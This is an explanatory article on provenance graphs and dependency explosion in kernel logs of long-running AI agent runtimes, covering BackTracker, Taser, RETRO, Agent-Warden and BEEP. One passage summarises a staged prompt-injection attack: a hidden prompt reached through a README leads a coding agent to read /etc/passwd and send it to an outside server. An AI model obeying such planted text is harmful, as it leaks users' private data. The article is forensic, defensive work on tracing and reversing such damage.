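# Dependency explosion in provenance graphs of long-running AI agent processes

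## Provenance graphs, system calls and the agent loop

A provenance graph records how information moved through a computer. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections. Each edge records that a process read or wrote a file, started another process or exchanged data over the network. Investigators have used such graphs since the early 2000s to trace an unwanted change back to its cause and find what else that cause affected.

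AI agents give people a new reason to use provenance graphs. In an agent, a language model picks actions and ordinary software carries them out, often for hours with nobody watching, and some of the resulting changes turn out to be wrong. Investigators normally assume that whatever a process writes may depend on everything it read earlier. Because an agent can spend days inside a single process, this assumption produces a huge number of links, most of them false. This problem is usually called dependency explosion.

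### From system calls to a graph

A program must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, for access to the disk or the network, and each such request is a system call. On Linux, `read` brings data from a file into the process and `write` sends data out. `fork` and `clone` create a child process, `execve` loads a different program into an existing process, and `connect` opens a network connection. Nearly all data entering or leaving a process passes through such calls, so the kernel is a natural place to log them. The Linux Audit Framework and Event Tracing for Windows both do this. Newer tools use eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs.

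*APTrace* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2020), a system for searching company-wide logs, gives each event four attributes: the process that acted, the object it acted on, the direction of data flow, and the time. These are enough to turn the log into a graph mechanically. Every process, file and connection becomes a node, and every log entry becomes an edge pointing in the direction the data flowed.

| Event | Edge |
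|---|---|
| A process reads a file or receives network data | file or connection → process |
| A process writes a file or sends network data | process → file or connection |
| A process creates another process | parent → child |
| A process loads a program with `execve` | program file → process |

Process creation counts as a data flow because the child's memory starts as a copy of the parent's. *Minos* (2026), a system that uses language models to search provenance graphs, still uses essentially this definition.

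### Backward and forward queries

The idea of searching such a graph for the cause of a break-in goes back to BackTracker, a tool from the University of Michigan. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) explains that an administrator who found a tampered file had to reconstruct the break-in by hand, from logs that mixed the intruder's actions with everyone else's. BackTracker was meant to solve this problem. It starts from the suspicious file or process, which King and Chen call the detection point, and returns the chains of events that could have led to it.

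They explain the search with a small log, in which six events turn out to matter:

- time 0: process A creates process B
- time 1: process B writes file 1
- time 3: process A reads file 0
- time 4: process A creates process C
- time 5: process C reads file 1
- time 6: process C writes file X

The administrator knows that file X has the wrong contents by time 10. The search reads the log backward from its end and gives each object it adds to the graph a time threshold, the latest time at which an event affecting that object could have contributed to the wrong contents. It skips the events at times 8 and 7 because they affect nothing in the graph. At time 6 process C wrote file X, so C joins the graph with a threshold of 6. File 1 joins because C read it at time 5, process A because it created C at time 4, and file 0 because A read it at time 3. The search skips the event at time 2, which also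 affects nothing in the graph. At time 1 process B wrote file 1, early enough for C to read the result, so B joins too. At time 0 A created B, which adds an edge between two processes already in the graph.

The thresholds keep late inputs out. If C had read some other file at time 7, that file would not appear in the answer, because C had already written X. A change to file 1 after time 5 would also be too late. Events that last for a while, such as two processes sharing memory, need a slightly longer rule. Suppose P affects O from time *x* to time *y*, and O has threshold *t*. The search adds P only if *x* < *t*, and gives it the threshold min(*t*, *y*). If B's write to file 1 had lasted from time 1 to time 7, the search would still add B, with a threshold of 5. Time order only removes inputs that arrived after the output, so whatever a process took in earlier stays in the graph, whether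 or not it made any difference.

King and Chen tested this on a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable machine that they put online to attract intruders. In March 2003 they found that someone had modified its login program. The log for that day held 155,344 objects and 1,204,166 events. The backward search reduced this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, still far too many to read. Hand-picked filtering rules then cut the graph to 24 objects and 28 events, a larger proportional reduction than the search had made. One rule ignores `/var/run/utmp`, a file that the login program both reads and writes, so that each session appears to depend on all earlier sessions. Another hides files that no process wrote during the period. King and Chen warn that ignoring objects or types of event can cut a vital link in the attack. Logging slowed the machine by 9% and produced 1.2 GB a day on their heaviest workload.

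BackTracker also does not log some weak influences. For example, a process that lists the directory `/tmp` strictly depends on every process that ever created, renamed or deleted a file there. King and Chen skip such events because, they argue, affecting something is not the same as controlling it, and an intruder would find it hard to get anything done through these channels alone.

A forward query traces a source to its effects. *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, by King, Mao and colleagues, added forward queries to BackTracker in 2005. In its example, an attacker replaces `ls`, the command that lists files, with a version that sends users' private files to a collection site. A forward query from the modified program finds whose files leaked. The query uses the same log but reverses the time test, so it includes an event if an object in the graph caused it after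 that object's threshold.

The six events above show the difference. Starting from file 0, the forward search adds A at time 3, when A reads the file, then C at time 4 and file X at time 6. It leaves out B because A created B at time 0, before reading file 0. It also leaves out file 1.

King and colleagues also joined the graphs of several machines by matching each packet that one machine sent with the packet that another received. They released a modified Slapper worm among four web servers, whose combined log contained 95,943 objects and about 1.6 million events. Starting from an alarm on one server, they traced the worm back to the server where it had entered and then forward to the other two. This tracking needs a log from every machine involved, so investigators can't follow a process's activity past its connection to a computer they don't control.

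### The loop of an agent runtime

Builders of agents often write "agent = model + harness", as does *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents. The harness, or agent runtime, is the program around the model that calls it, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. Runtimes range from products with millions of users to Mini-SWE-Agent, about 100 lines of Python with a loop, a single tool for shell commands and a list of messages. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Engineers often treat it as what *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) calls "a stateless service", which turns a prompt into text.

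Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime combines the user's request with its own instructions and sends them to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run `ls` and report the output. The runtime executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

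The model's context is the text it receives at a given step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the contents of a file the agent read in round 3 are normally still in the prompt in round 50. Models can take in only a limited amount of text, and when a conversation approaches the limit, the runtime replaces older material with something shorter, such as a summary.

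Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a typical short session, in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file called `auth.ts`. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then reads two files, edits one of them and requests a second test run, which succeeds. The session uses five tool calls, one of which edits a file.

The kernel's log of the same session would be much messier. The runtime process writes to an encrypted network connection to the model provider and reads the reply from it. It creates a child process for a shell, the shell starts the test program, and the test program may start more processes and open many files. The output returns to the runtime through a pipe, a channel between processes that BackTracker treats like a file. The runtime then writes to the encrypted connection again, this time including the test output. No entry is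 labelled "tool call", and the log doesn't record the reason for any of these steps.

### Where tools run

The structure of the graph around a tool call depends on where the tool runs. If a file-reading tool is a function inside the runtime, the runtime process makes the `read` calls, so the graph gets an edge directly from the file to the runtime. Codex's shell tool instead spawns new processes, so the files connect to the child process, and the child connects to the runtime through its creation and through the pipe that returns its output.

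Tools can also run in a separate server. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, the runtime can either launch the server as a subprocess and exchange messages with it over standard input and output, or connect to it over HTTP. An HTTP server may be on somebody else's machine, in which case the local log records the connection but not what the tool did.

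Agent runtimes can keep their own traces, so the main reason to log in the kernel is to capture what child processes do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing agent runs and describes a graph whose nodes include tool invocations, retrieved documents and claims. Such a trace is much closer to what the agent was trying to do than a kernel log is. But if the agent writes a script and runs it, the runtime may record only the command, and not the files the script changed. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) tested a case of this kind, in which one process influenced another through a file. Its eBPF monitor reconstructed the chain, which was missing from the application's own trace, and added 0.2–3.5% to running time. The test used a controlled scenario, so it shows that the gap exists but not how often it matters in practice.

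### Why one process may live for days

Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK*, a guide for developers who run agents on their own servers, describes every running agent as "a long-lived process tied to local state." Each session gets one runtime process and has no timeout of its own. For a quick job such as extracting data from an invoice, the guide recommends a container (an isolated environment for running software) that lasts only until the task is done. But it also describes agents that answer incoming email, or a chat bot that handles continuous traffic from Slack. Such a process has no obvious end point other than a restart.

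Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, found that the central component of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, is an always-on process called the gateway. It receives messages from Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack and other channels, passes them to the right session and provides the environment in which agents invoke local tools. So one process can handle several unrelated conversations as well as a very long one.

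A process and a conversation don't have to start and end together, though. Anthropic's software can save the transcript, shut down while the user is away and load the transcript into a new process later. The kernel's log then contains two processes linked by the saved file.

### Reversing an agent's changes

Suppose that on Tuesday an agent reads a web page with malicious instructions, and on Thursday its owner notices that a configuration file is wrong. Restoring Tuesday's backup would throw away two days of good work. Version control helps with files inside a project, but an agent with a shell can also install packages, change system settings or schedule jobs, which the project's history doesn't record.

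A provenance graph allows a more selective recovery. A backward query from the configuration file should lead to the web page, among other candidates. A forward query from the page then lists the files and processes it may have affected, and the owner can restore or remove those and keep the rest. The list must also include later events, because deleting a file that the agent created would destroy any edits a person has since made to it.

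In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) staged an attack that shows what such a trail contains. They told a coding agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read the system's `/etc/passwd` file and sent it to an outside server. Their monitor recorded 521 events between the first fetch and the final transfer and merged them into 37. The graph identifies what data left the machine and where it went.

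A false dependency links an input to an output it did not affect, which leads an owner who is undoing changes to reverse good work. A missed dependency, where a real influence left no path in the graph, leaves damage in place. King and Chen noted that logging at the operating system level "considers the application as a whole" and cannot separate what happens inside it. This can create false dependencies, so later systems try to divide a process into smaller units. For an agent, the application is the runtime, and every file it reads and every model reply goes into the same node.

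## How one long-lived process makes later files depend on everything before them

A kernel log can show that a process read two files and then wrote a third, but not what the program did in between. The program may have copied the first file into the third, combined the two, or ignored both and written today's date. All three runs leave the same log entries. Anyone who builds a provenance graph from the log therefore needs a rule for linking a process's outputs to its inputs. The usual rule is conservative and treats every earlier input as a possible source of each output.

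Formally, suppose a process receives input *i* at time *t*(*i*) and produces output *o* at time *t*(*o*). Under the rule, *o* depends on the set

D(*o*) = { *i* : *t*(*i*) < *t*(*o*) }

The advantage of the rule is that it includes every input that influenced an output, provided the log recorded both events, because such an input must have arrived first. More exact methods follow data through the program's memory, one instruction at a time. *Lprov* (Wang, Kwon et al., 2018) notes that most tools of this kind slow programs so much that people rarely use them in production. These tools also have trouble when an input affects a decision without any of its bytes reaching the output.

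An input really mattered only if the output would have been different without it. A log can't establish this, because it records only the run that happened. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues point out that a log can show that a sub-agent (a helper agent that a main agent starts) sent a message, but not that the message changed the outcome. Their graph model never creates an edge from order in time alone, because "temporal adjacency alone does not establish dependence". The conservative rule, by contrast, treats order within a process as sufficient.

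### Stored edges and implied pairs

The graph itself stays fairly small. Each read or write adds one edge, so a process that alternates between reading and writing, *n* times each, adds 2*n* edges. The number of dependencies that these edges imply grows much faster. The first write depends on one input, the second on two, and the last on all *n*, which gives

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

input-output pairs. With *n* = 1,000, the graph stores 2,000 edges and implies 500,500 pairs. If each write really used only the read just before it, 1,000 of those pairs are real, or about 0.2%.

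The pairs appear when an investigator runs a query, so nobody has to store them. A backward query from the last write returns all 1,000 inputs and whatever those inputs depended on.

The number of implied pairs depends heavily on how long a single process runs. Ten processes that each do 100 rounds perform the same 1,000 reads and 1,000 writes as one process that does 1,000 rounds, but they imply only 10 × 5,050 = 50,500 pairs, about a tenth as many. This is why researchers first ran into the problem with servers and browsers. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013), for example, deals with a Firefox process that had 225 connections, one of them malicious. The total also depends on the order of reads and writes. A process that does *n* reads and then *n* writes implies *n*² pairs, while one that does all its writes first implies none.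 Agents tend to alternate between the two, since the model receives the result of one step before it generates the next.

### A seven-step session

Consider a short coding session in which an agent does the following:

1. It reads `README.md`.
2. It fetches a web page.
3. It reads `config.yaml`.
4. It writes `client.py`, using the page and the config file.
5. It runs the project's tests in a child process. The child reads `client.py`, writes `report.txt` and returns its output to the runtime.
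6. It corrects the spelling in `README.md`, using only the text from step 1.
7. It deletes `old_client.py` because the tests passed.

We assume that the runtime process does all the reading, fetching and writing itself, except for the tests, and we count its exchanges with the model as internal to it. We also leave out the user's request because it would only add one more input to every row. Under these assumptions, the runtime itself makes three changes, in steps 4, 6 and 7.

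| Change by the runtime | Inputs under the conservative rule | Inputs that mattered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4: write `client.py` | `README.md`, page, `config.yaml` | page, `config.yaml` |
| Step 6: correct `README.md` | `README.md`, page, `config.yaml`, test output | `README.md` |
| Step 7: delete `old_client.py` | `README.md`, page, `config.yaml`, test output | test output |

After only seven steps, the rule implies 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 pairs. Four are real dependencies, and the other seven are false.

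The least obvious row is the deletion in step 7. The test output determined whether the deletion took place, which makes this a control dependency. A deletion writes no text to a file, so a method that looked for copied text would miss this dependency.

The page influenced the deletion indirectly. The agent used the page to write `client.py`, the tests ran that code, and their success led to the deletion. A graph with only the four real pairs and the edges of the test process would still contain this path, so the direct pair from the page to the deletion adds no correct information.

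The table leaves out `report.txt` because the child process wrote it. The runtime started that process after step 4, so under the rule `report.txt` depends on `README.md`, the page and `config.yaml` as well as `client.py`.

### What this does to undo

Suppose the owner later learns that the web page was malicious and runs a forward query from it. The page enters the runtime at step 2, so the query returns everything the runtime and its child changed afterwards: `client.py`, `report.txt`, the corrected `README.md` and the deletion. An owner who trusts the result would revert all four changes.

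Three of these reversals make sense. The agent wrote `client.py` from the page, `report.txt` describes tests of that code, and a successful test of possibly hostile code was a poor reason to delete the old client. But the spelling correction used only text the agent had read before fetching the page, so it should survive. In this session, restoring a backup from just before step 2 would have had the same effect as the query. This holds for any single process under the conservative rule, because a forward query from an input returns everything the process did after receiving it.

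Losing one spelling correction hardly matters, but after a session of several days, the list could be so long that the owner gives up on selective undo.

Missed dependencies are probably worse for security than false ones, because people have little reason to inspect a file that the query left out. If the graph had no link from the page to `client.py`, the attacker's code would stay in the project. If it had no link from the test output to the deletion, the owner would remove `client.py` without restoring `old_client.py`, leaving the project with no client.

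*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) measured both kinds of error. Taser marks everything that depends on an attack as tainted, reverts the tainted file changes and keeps the rest. Its policies range from cautious ones, which follow nearly every kind of dependency, to optimistic ones, which ignore some.

In one of Goel and colleagues' tests of Taser, an attacker created an account for himself by editing the password file, stored 500 illegal pictures and returned two days later to add two more. Every login reads the password file, so the policies that follow file contents tainted all later logins, including the legitimate ones. The researchers then set Taser to ignore taint from the password file. A week after the attack, the most cautious policy they tested still detected the second visit, because the attacker had entered a home directory that was already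 tainted. That policy also reverted seven legitimate changes, compared with the 4,154 that would have been lost by reverting everything since the attack. The other two policies reverted no legitimate changes but missed the second visit.

In a second test, an attacker guessed a password and uploaded pictures to a photo site that ran on the Apache web server, whose worker processes each handle many connections. The correct repair consisted of 39 actions. Taser reverted 11 legitimate changes when it treated a worker's connections as separate, but under the same policy it reverted 415 when a tainted worker stayed tainted for the rest of its life, and 701 if the repair took place a week after the attack. Goel and colleagues write that Taser would have reverted everything anyone did on the photo site after the attack if Apache did not regularly kill its workers and start new ones. An agent runtime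 that runs for days without a restart is closer to this worst case.

### Repair by running things again

One way to find out which dependencies are real is to repeat the affected work and see what changes. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes RETRO, a system that does this. RETRO removes the attacker's action, restores the files it changed, and reruns later actions that used those files, unless their inputs are equivalent to what they were the first time. For example, if an attacker added an account to the password file and Alice later logged in, RETRO can rerun just the function that looked up her entry. If the function returns the same entry, RETRO doesn't need to rerun the rest of her login session.

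Kim and colleagues tested RETRO on Taser's six scenarios and found that it repaired all of them without false positives or false negatives, though two required help from the user. Taser's best policy avoided both kinds of error in three of the six. However, RETRO's overhead was high. Programs took 35–127% longer to run, and the logs took up 4–150 GB a day.

This approach is harder to apply to an agent. Rerunning the seven-step session without the page would require calling the model again, and the model might write a different client or skip the spelling correction. RETRO can handle a program that makes somewhat different system calls when rerun, but a new model reply could change every later step.

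*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's own record of its steps. After someone identifies a faulty memory, the method traces the steps that may have used it, spares those with independent support from trusted sources, and replays only the affected steps that matter for the answer. This check should spare a step like the spelling correction. The method repairs the agent's trace and stored memory, but it can't undo irreversible actions the agent took outside them.

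Few agent systems offer any repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27. None of the works reported how often recovery from corruption succeeds or what resources it requires.

Most practical undo tools for coding agents choose which changes to undo by when they happened. OpenDev, the agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), logs each file operation with the file's earlier contents and can also restore the project from a snapshot. Neither method records which input led to a change. The operation log also covers only changes the agent makes through its own tools, so in the example it would miss `report.txt`, which the test process wrote.

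### How false dependencies spread

False dependencies also spread between processes. When a process starts a child, the rule makes the child depend on every input the parent has received. If an agent runs 200 commands, the last one starts out dependent on everything the agent has read and on the output of the previous 199. Dependencies also pass from child to parent. If a test program opens hundreds of files and then returns a line of output to the runtime, the runtime depends on all of those files.

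Files carry dependencies to processes that have no other connection with the agent. Suppose a second agent reads the corrected `README.md` the next day. The graph then contains a path from the malicious page, through the first runtime and the file, to everything the second agent writes, even though the file contains nothing from the page. The photo site in the Taser test had the same problem because its software read a shared file, `albumdb.dat`, on every connection. One tainted write to that file tainted every later connection, and Goel and colleagues had to exempt the file by hand to reduce the errors to the 11 above.

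The worst cases are files that many programs read when they start. King and Chen give two examples from the Linux shell bash. Bash reads `/etc/mtab`, a list of mounted disks, so everything a shell does depends on every program that mounted or unmounted a disk before the shell started. It also reads a history file that earlier shells wrote as they exited, which links each shell to all the shells before it. King and Chen call these true dependencies because the shell does read the files, but they suggest hiding them at first, as with `utmp`.

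Shared libraries, files of code that many programs load, have a similar effect. *Lprov* (Wang et al.) reports that the text editor Vim links to 14 of them and Firefox to more than 20. Under the conservative rule, everything a program writes depends on every library it loaded, even if it never called the library's functions.

When Gui and colleagues traced a phishing attack on Windows, the graph had about 30,750 nodes and took more than four hours to produce. Library files and the Windows file manager, `explorer.exe`, often add large numbers of harmless events to such graphs, so analysts exclude them. But an attacker who knows this can run malicious code inside `explorer.exe`, and a fixed exclusion would then hide the attack. Gui and colleagues therefore want analysts to choose exclusions for each case, after checking, for instance, that nobody has modified the library files.

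Joining the graphs of several machines makes the problem worse. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2024) warn in *HADES* that adding an edge for every network connection between two machines creates many false dependencies, in addition to those within each machine.

### Agent-Warden's one-way marker

Agent-Warden, the kernel monitor that Cui and colleagues published in September 2026, applies a simplified form of the conservative rule to agents. It gives each process and each regular file a marker that is either 0 or 1. The agent's own process starts at 1, and the marker spreads according to four rules:

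- A new process inherits its parent's marker, and a process keeps its marker when it loads a different program.
- When a marked process writes to a file, the file becomes marked. Renaming the file doesn't remove the marker.
- When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process becomes marked.
- When a marked child process exits, its parent becomes marked.

Cui and colleagues express the rules as a single update. Let τ be the list of all markers, and let *C* be a matrix with a 1 for the flow that the current event creates and 0 everywhere else. Then

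τ(*t* + 1) = τ(*t*) ∨ (τ(*t*) ⊗ *C*(*t*))

where ∨ means "or" and ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition. This looks more complicated than it is. If an event carries influence from *u* to *v*, then *v*'s new marker is 1 if either *u* or *v* had a 1 before, and nothing else changes. In the kernel, Agent-Warden updates only the one or two markers involved and never builds the matrix.

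No event resets a marker from 1 to 0, so a marked process stays marked until it exits. But a file can lose its marker by accident, because Agent-Warden attaches the marker to the kernel's in-memory record of the file. The marker disappears when the machine restarts or the kernel frees that record to save memory, which causes a missed dependency.

The test scenario best shows the purpose of the fourth rule, which is the unusual one. The agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and then renamed it. A monitoring script that the agent hadn't started ran `cat` to read the renamed file and later wrote to its own log. `cat` became marked when it read the file, but the monitoring script that had started it was still unmarked. When `cat` exited, the fourth rule passed the marker up to the monitoring script. Agent-Warden doesn't follow data through pipes, so it needed this rule to connect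 the script's log entry to the agent.

Cui and colleagues ran this scenario 30 times with each of two versions of Agent-Warden, which store the markers differently, on each of two machines, one x86-64 and one ARM64. All the expected links appeared in all 120 runs. They measured the 0.2–3.5% overhead on a separate, synthetic workload that repeated a cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times. The 3.5% overhead was on the ARM64 machine, and the slowdown on the x86-64 machine was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

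These are good results for overhead and for finding a known chain. They don't show how many false links Agent-Warden adds, because Cui and colleagues checked only that the expected links were present. They acknowledge that the fourth rule adds false links whenever a parent doesn't use its child's output, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

This could happen often on a busy machine. If a process outlives its parent, Linux assigns it a new parent, which may be `systemd`, the program that starts and supervises the system's services. Cui and colleagues mention that the exit of such a process may then be linked to `systemd`, and they leave this case to future work. If `systemd` became marked, the first rule would pass the marker to every service it started from then on.

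In the seven-step session, the runtime is marked before step 1, and `client.py`, `report.txt` and `README.md` are marked by the end. Agent-Warden doesn't track network connections or deletions, so it records neither the malicious page nor the deletion in step 7. Reading `config.yaml` changes nothing because the runtime is already marked and the file isn't.

An owner who wants to undo the effects of the page therefore gets a list of three files that the agent or its child wrote, including the harmless spelling correction. The list would be the same if `config.yaml` had caused the trouble. A yes-or-no marker can show that an agent touched something, but not which input mattered. Giving each input its own marker would identify the inputs, but as long as the whole runtime counts as one node, it would collect every marker and pass them all to each file it wrote afterwards.

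## BEEP: splitting a process at the passes of its event loop

A browser may stay open for days, but most of its work consists of small, separate jobs, such as loading a page or saving a file. If the log showed where each job began and ended, a query could follow the inputs of one job and ignore the others. BEEP (Binary-based Execution Partition), which Lee and colleagues published in 2013, adds these boundaries to the log. It works on a program's compiled binary and doesn't need the source code.

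BEEP relies on long-running programs spending most of their time in a few event loops. An event loop waits for an event, such as a key press or a network request, handles it, and goes back to waiting. BEEP treats each pass through such a loop as a unit. Within a unit, it still applies the conservative rule that an output depends on everything the unit had read by then. The output also depends on the inputs of any earlier unit that handed work to this one, but on nothing else the process read.

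Splitting the process this way can remove many false dependencies. In the earlier example of 1,000 alternating reads and writes, the 500,500 implied pairs would drop to 1,000 if each pass did one read and one write and no data moved between passes.

Lee and colleagues looked at 94 popular open-source programs that tend to run for a long time, including web servers, email clients, text editors and video players, and found an event loop in every one. In 12 of them the loop was in a shared library for building user interfaces, such as GTK+, rather than in the program's own code. A loop is only useful for tracing if its passes deal with independent inputs. Lee and colleagues examined this more closely in 14 programs, all of which followed one of three patterns.

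### w3m, sshd and Apache

The text-based browser w3m has the simplest structure. It is a single process with a loop that waits for keyboard or mouse input and carries out the request. It finishes each request before starting the next, so each pass of the loop is one complete job.

The event loop of the remote login server sshd accepts a connection, creates a child process with `fork`, and goes back to waiting. The child serves the connection and exits. It has no event loop, so BEEP counts its whole run as one unit. The ordinary audit log already records the fork, which links the child to the pass that created it.

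The Apache web server divides the handling of a request between threads, which run in parallel and share the memory of one process. A listener thread accepts a connection, puts its details in a queue and then accepts the next one. A worker thread takes the details out of the queue and answers the request. Each request therefore takes two units, one pass of the listener's loop and one pass of the worker's. The handover happens in memory, so no system call shows which listener pass supplied which worker pass.

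### Finding the loops in a binary

Firefox contains 25,564 loops, and very few of them are event loops. Event loops are usually at the top level, meaning that no other loop encloses them, so BEEP looks for top-level loops whose passes make system calls that receive input or produce output. Requiring these system calls rules out top-level loops that only do things like free memory when the program exits.

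It is hard to tell from the binary alone whether a loop is at the top level, because another loop may call the function that contains it through an address that the program computes only at run time. BEEP therefore needs training runs, in which someone uses the program normally while BEEP records every loop pass and system call. Lee and colleagues used one to three runs per program. Training slows a program by a factor of about 10 to 200, but it isn't needed on every run.

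Marking only the top-level loop isn't always enough. In the email client Pine, the outer loop chooses between the main menu and the list of messages, and each of these screens has an inner loop. A user who opens twenty messages in a row never leaves the inner loop, so if BEEP marked only the outer passes, all twenty messages would fall into one unit, and a file saved from the last message would appear to depend on the other nineteen. Lee and colleagues therefore set BEEP to search the top two levels of loops. In Firefox this left 1,863 loops, of which nine made input or output calls, one for each type of thread. Pine had three such loops and Apache had two.

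BEEP then rewrites the binary, adding a system call at the head of each of these loops to mark where one pass ends and the next begins. It uses `kill`, which programs normally use to send signals to each other, with special arguments that give the loop, the pass and the nesting level. The audit system can log these calls like any others, so the markers appear in order among the program's other events.

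### The request queue and the log buffer

Once BEEP divides Apache into passes, the listener's unit reads the request and the worker's unit sends the reply. Without a link between the two units, a backward query from the reply would not reach the request. BEEP therefore has to find the memory instructions that carry work from one unit to another, so that it can log them.

BEEP can't simply log every link between passes through memory, because that would bring back the dependency explosion. After each request, an Apache worker adds an entry to a log buffer, an area of memory that the server saves to disk from time to time. To add it, the worker must first read how full the buffer is, a value written by an earlier pass. Each pass therefore depends on the one before it, and through that one on all earlier passes.

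Lee and colleagues use the term "low-level dependencies" for links like the log buffer, and for links that come from memory management or from counters that a program keeps about its own activity. They call links like the request queue "workflow dependencies" because these carry a job from one stage to the next.

BEEP tells the two apart by checking which units use the same object. Apache allocates a new block of memory for each request, and only the units that handle that request use the block. The log buffer, however, is the same on every worker pass. During training, BEEP records each block of memory the program allocates and each instruction that reads or writes one. It keeps only the instructions that access a different block on each pass, and only if that block links two units.

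If the listener accepts request A on one pass and request B on the next, the same instruction writes A's block the first time and B's the second, so BEEP keeps it. BEEP also keeps the worker's instruction that reads A's block on one pass and B's on another. It discards the instructions that read and update the log buffer because they touch the same block every time.

Very few instructions pass this test. In Apache, 67 instructions touched objects that linked units, and 31 of them carried workflow. Many of the 31 handled different fields of the same request, so BEEP needed to log only two. In Firefox, BEEP started with 671 instructions, found 12 that carried workflow, and again logged two.

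The test assumes that anything all the units share is housekeeping data. This is reasonable for a web server but would fail for an agent, because an agent runtime normally keeps the conversation in a list that it reads on every pass of its loop. BEEP would therefore discard the list through which one step influences the next.

### Tracing a file through a 12-line log

Lee and colleagues demonstrate the search with a small log in which the marker for each pass follows that pass's events. An investigator wants to know where the file `keylog` came from.

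| Line | Process | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | reads from x.x.x.x |
| 2 | 135 | writes to memory address 0x401030 |
| 3 | 135 | marker: loop 1, pass 2 |
| 4 | 135 | reads from y.y.y.y |
| 5 | 135 | writes to memory address 0x400360 |
| 6 | 135 | marker: loop 1, pass 3 |
| 7 | 273 | reads the file `hosts` |
| 8 | 135 | reads memory address 0x400360 |
| 9 | 135 | creates process 399 |
| 10 | 135 | marker: loop 2, pass 1 |
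| 11 | 273 | reads from z.z.z.z |
| 12 | 399 | writes the file `keylog` |

The search starts at line 12, where process 399 wrote the file. No markers divide this process, so it counts as a single unit, and the search labels it relevant. Line 11 belongs to process 273, which is not connected to anything in the graph, so the search skips it.

The marker at line 10 shows that the preceding events of process 135 belong to the first pass of loop 2. That pass created process 399 at line 9, so the pass is relevant too. It read memory address 0x400360 at line 8, so the search starts looking for what wrote to that address. The search skips line 7, which is another event of process 273.

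At line 6, the search reaches the third pass of loop 1. This pass is relevant because it wrote to 0x400360 at line 5, so the connection it read at line 4 joins the graph. The search then stops looking for 0x400360, because the write replaced whatever was there before. Lines 1 to 3 belong to an earlier pass of loop 1. The search leaves them out because that pass wrote to an address that no relevant unit read.

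The search returns a single chain from y.y.y.y through processes 135 and 399 to `keylog`. BackTracker would also have included x.x.x.x, because process 135 read from it before creating process 399. The graph shows process 135 as one node with only the relevant inputs attached, so the investigator sees no units or memory addresses. A similar search runs forward from a cause to its effects.

### A phishing email and four older heuristics

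The Firefox process with 225 connections was part of an attack that Lee and colleagues staged. Over 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites in Firefox and received 14 emails in Pine. One email was a phishing message. The user clicked its link, and Firefox downloaded a program that opened a back door when it ran. The investigator had to trace the back door to the email.

| Method | Processes | Files | Connections | Edges |
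|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit log | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| File offsets | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| Taser's socket intervals | 50 | 14 | 39 | 145 |
| BEEP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 |

BEEP's graph led to the right website and email. Researchers had already tried several simpler ways to remove false dependencies, and none worked here.

One method is to use timestamps and assume that a file came from whichever connection was active just before the process wrote it. In this case, that would wrongly attribute the file to a connection to Google. Firefox puts the request to save a file in a queue for another thread to carry out later, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the write.

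Treating each thread as a unit also fails. Different threads loaded the page and saved the file, so the link between those steps would disappear. Programs such as Firefox and Apache reuse threads too, so one thread may handle many unrelated requests.

*An Empirical Study of Automatic Event Reconstruction Systems* (Jeyaraman and Atallah, 2006) describes the file-offset method, which records which part of a file each call reads or writes. If one process changes the start of a file and another reads only the end, the method doesn't link them. It removed nothing from the phishing graph because Pine always reads a whole message, and Firefox and the shell each accessed the whole downloaded program.

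Taser's method, by Goel and colleagues, came closest. It begins a new interval whenever a server process reads from a different remote connection, and it treats the intervals as independent. Other processes have a single interval for their whole lifetime. This removed more than 200 connections, mostly from Firefox, but it couldn't separate the emails because Pine reads them from files. It also cut the link between Firefox's network read and its file write, which took place in different threads. The resulting graph had less than half the edges of the original, but no path in it led to the phishing email.

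So none of these methods could replace a record of what happened inside the process. Jeyaraman and Atallah had already tested how well four earlier tools, including BackTracker, linked system calls within a program. All four had high rates of false links, up to 96%. The tests didn't cover file offsets.

### How much smaller the graphs became

Lee and colleagues also tested BEEP on ordinary computer use. They gave a laptop with 14 instrumented programs to someone outside the research team, who used it over a 24-hour period that included eight hours of sleep. In the thirteenth hour, a colleague broke in through a flaw in the file server ProFTPD, installed a back door, and edited `.bash_history` to hide the commands.

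Tracing the back door to its origin was easy even with the ordinary log, because no process on the path had run for long. The forward query was much harder, because each shell that the user opened after the attack read the edited history and so appeared tainted, along with everything started from it. With the ordinary log, the forward query returned 348 processes and 512 files. BEEP reduced this to four processes and the history file, because it found no workflow link between the unit that read the history and the units that ran the user's commands.

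BEEP found 38 memory instructions in bash that could link units, and rejected all of them. That was right in this case, but if the attacker had planted a command in the history and the user had recalled it with the up arrow, BEEP would probably have missed the connection.

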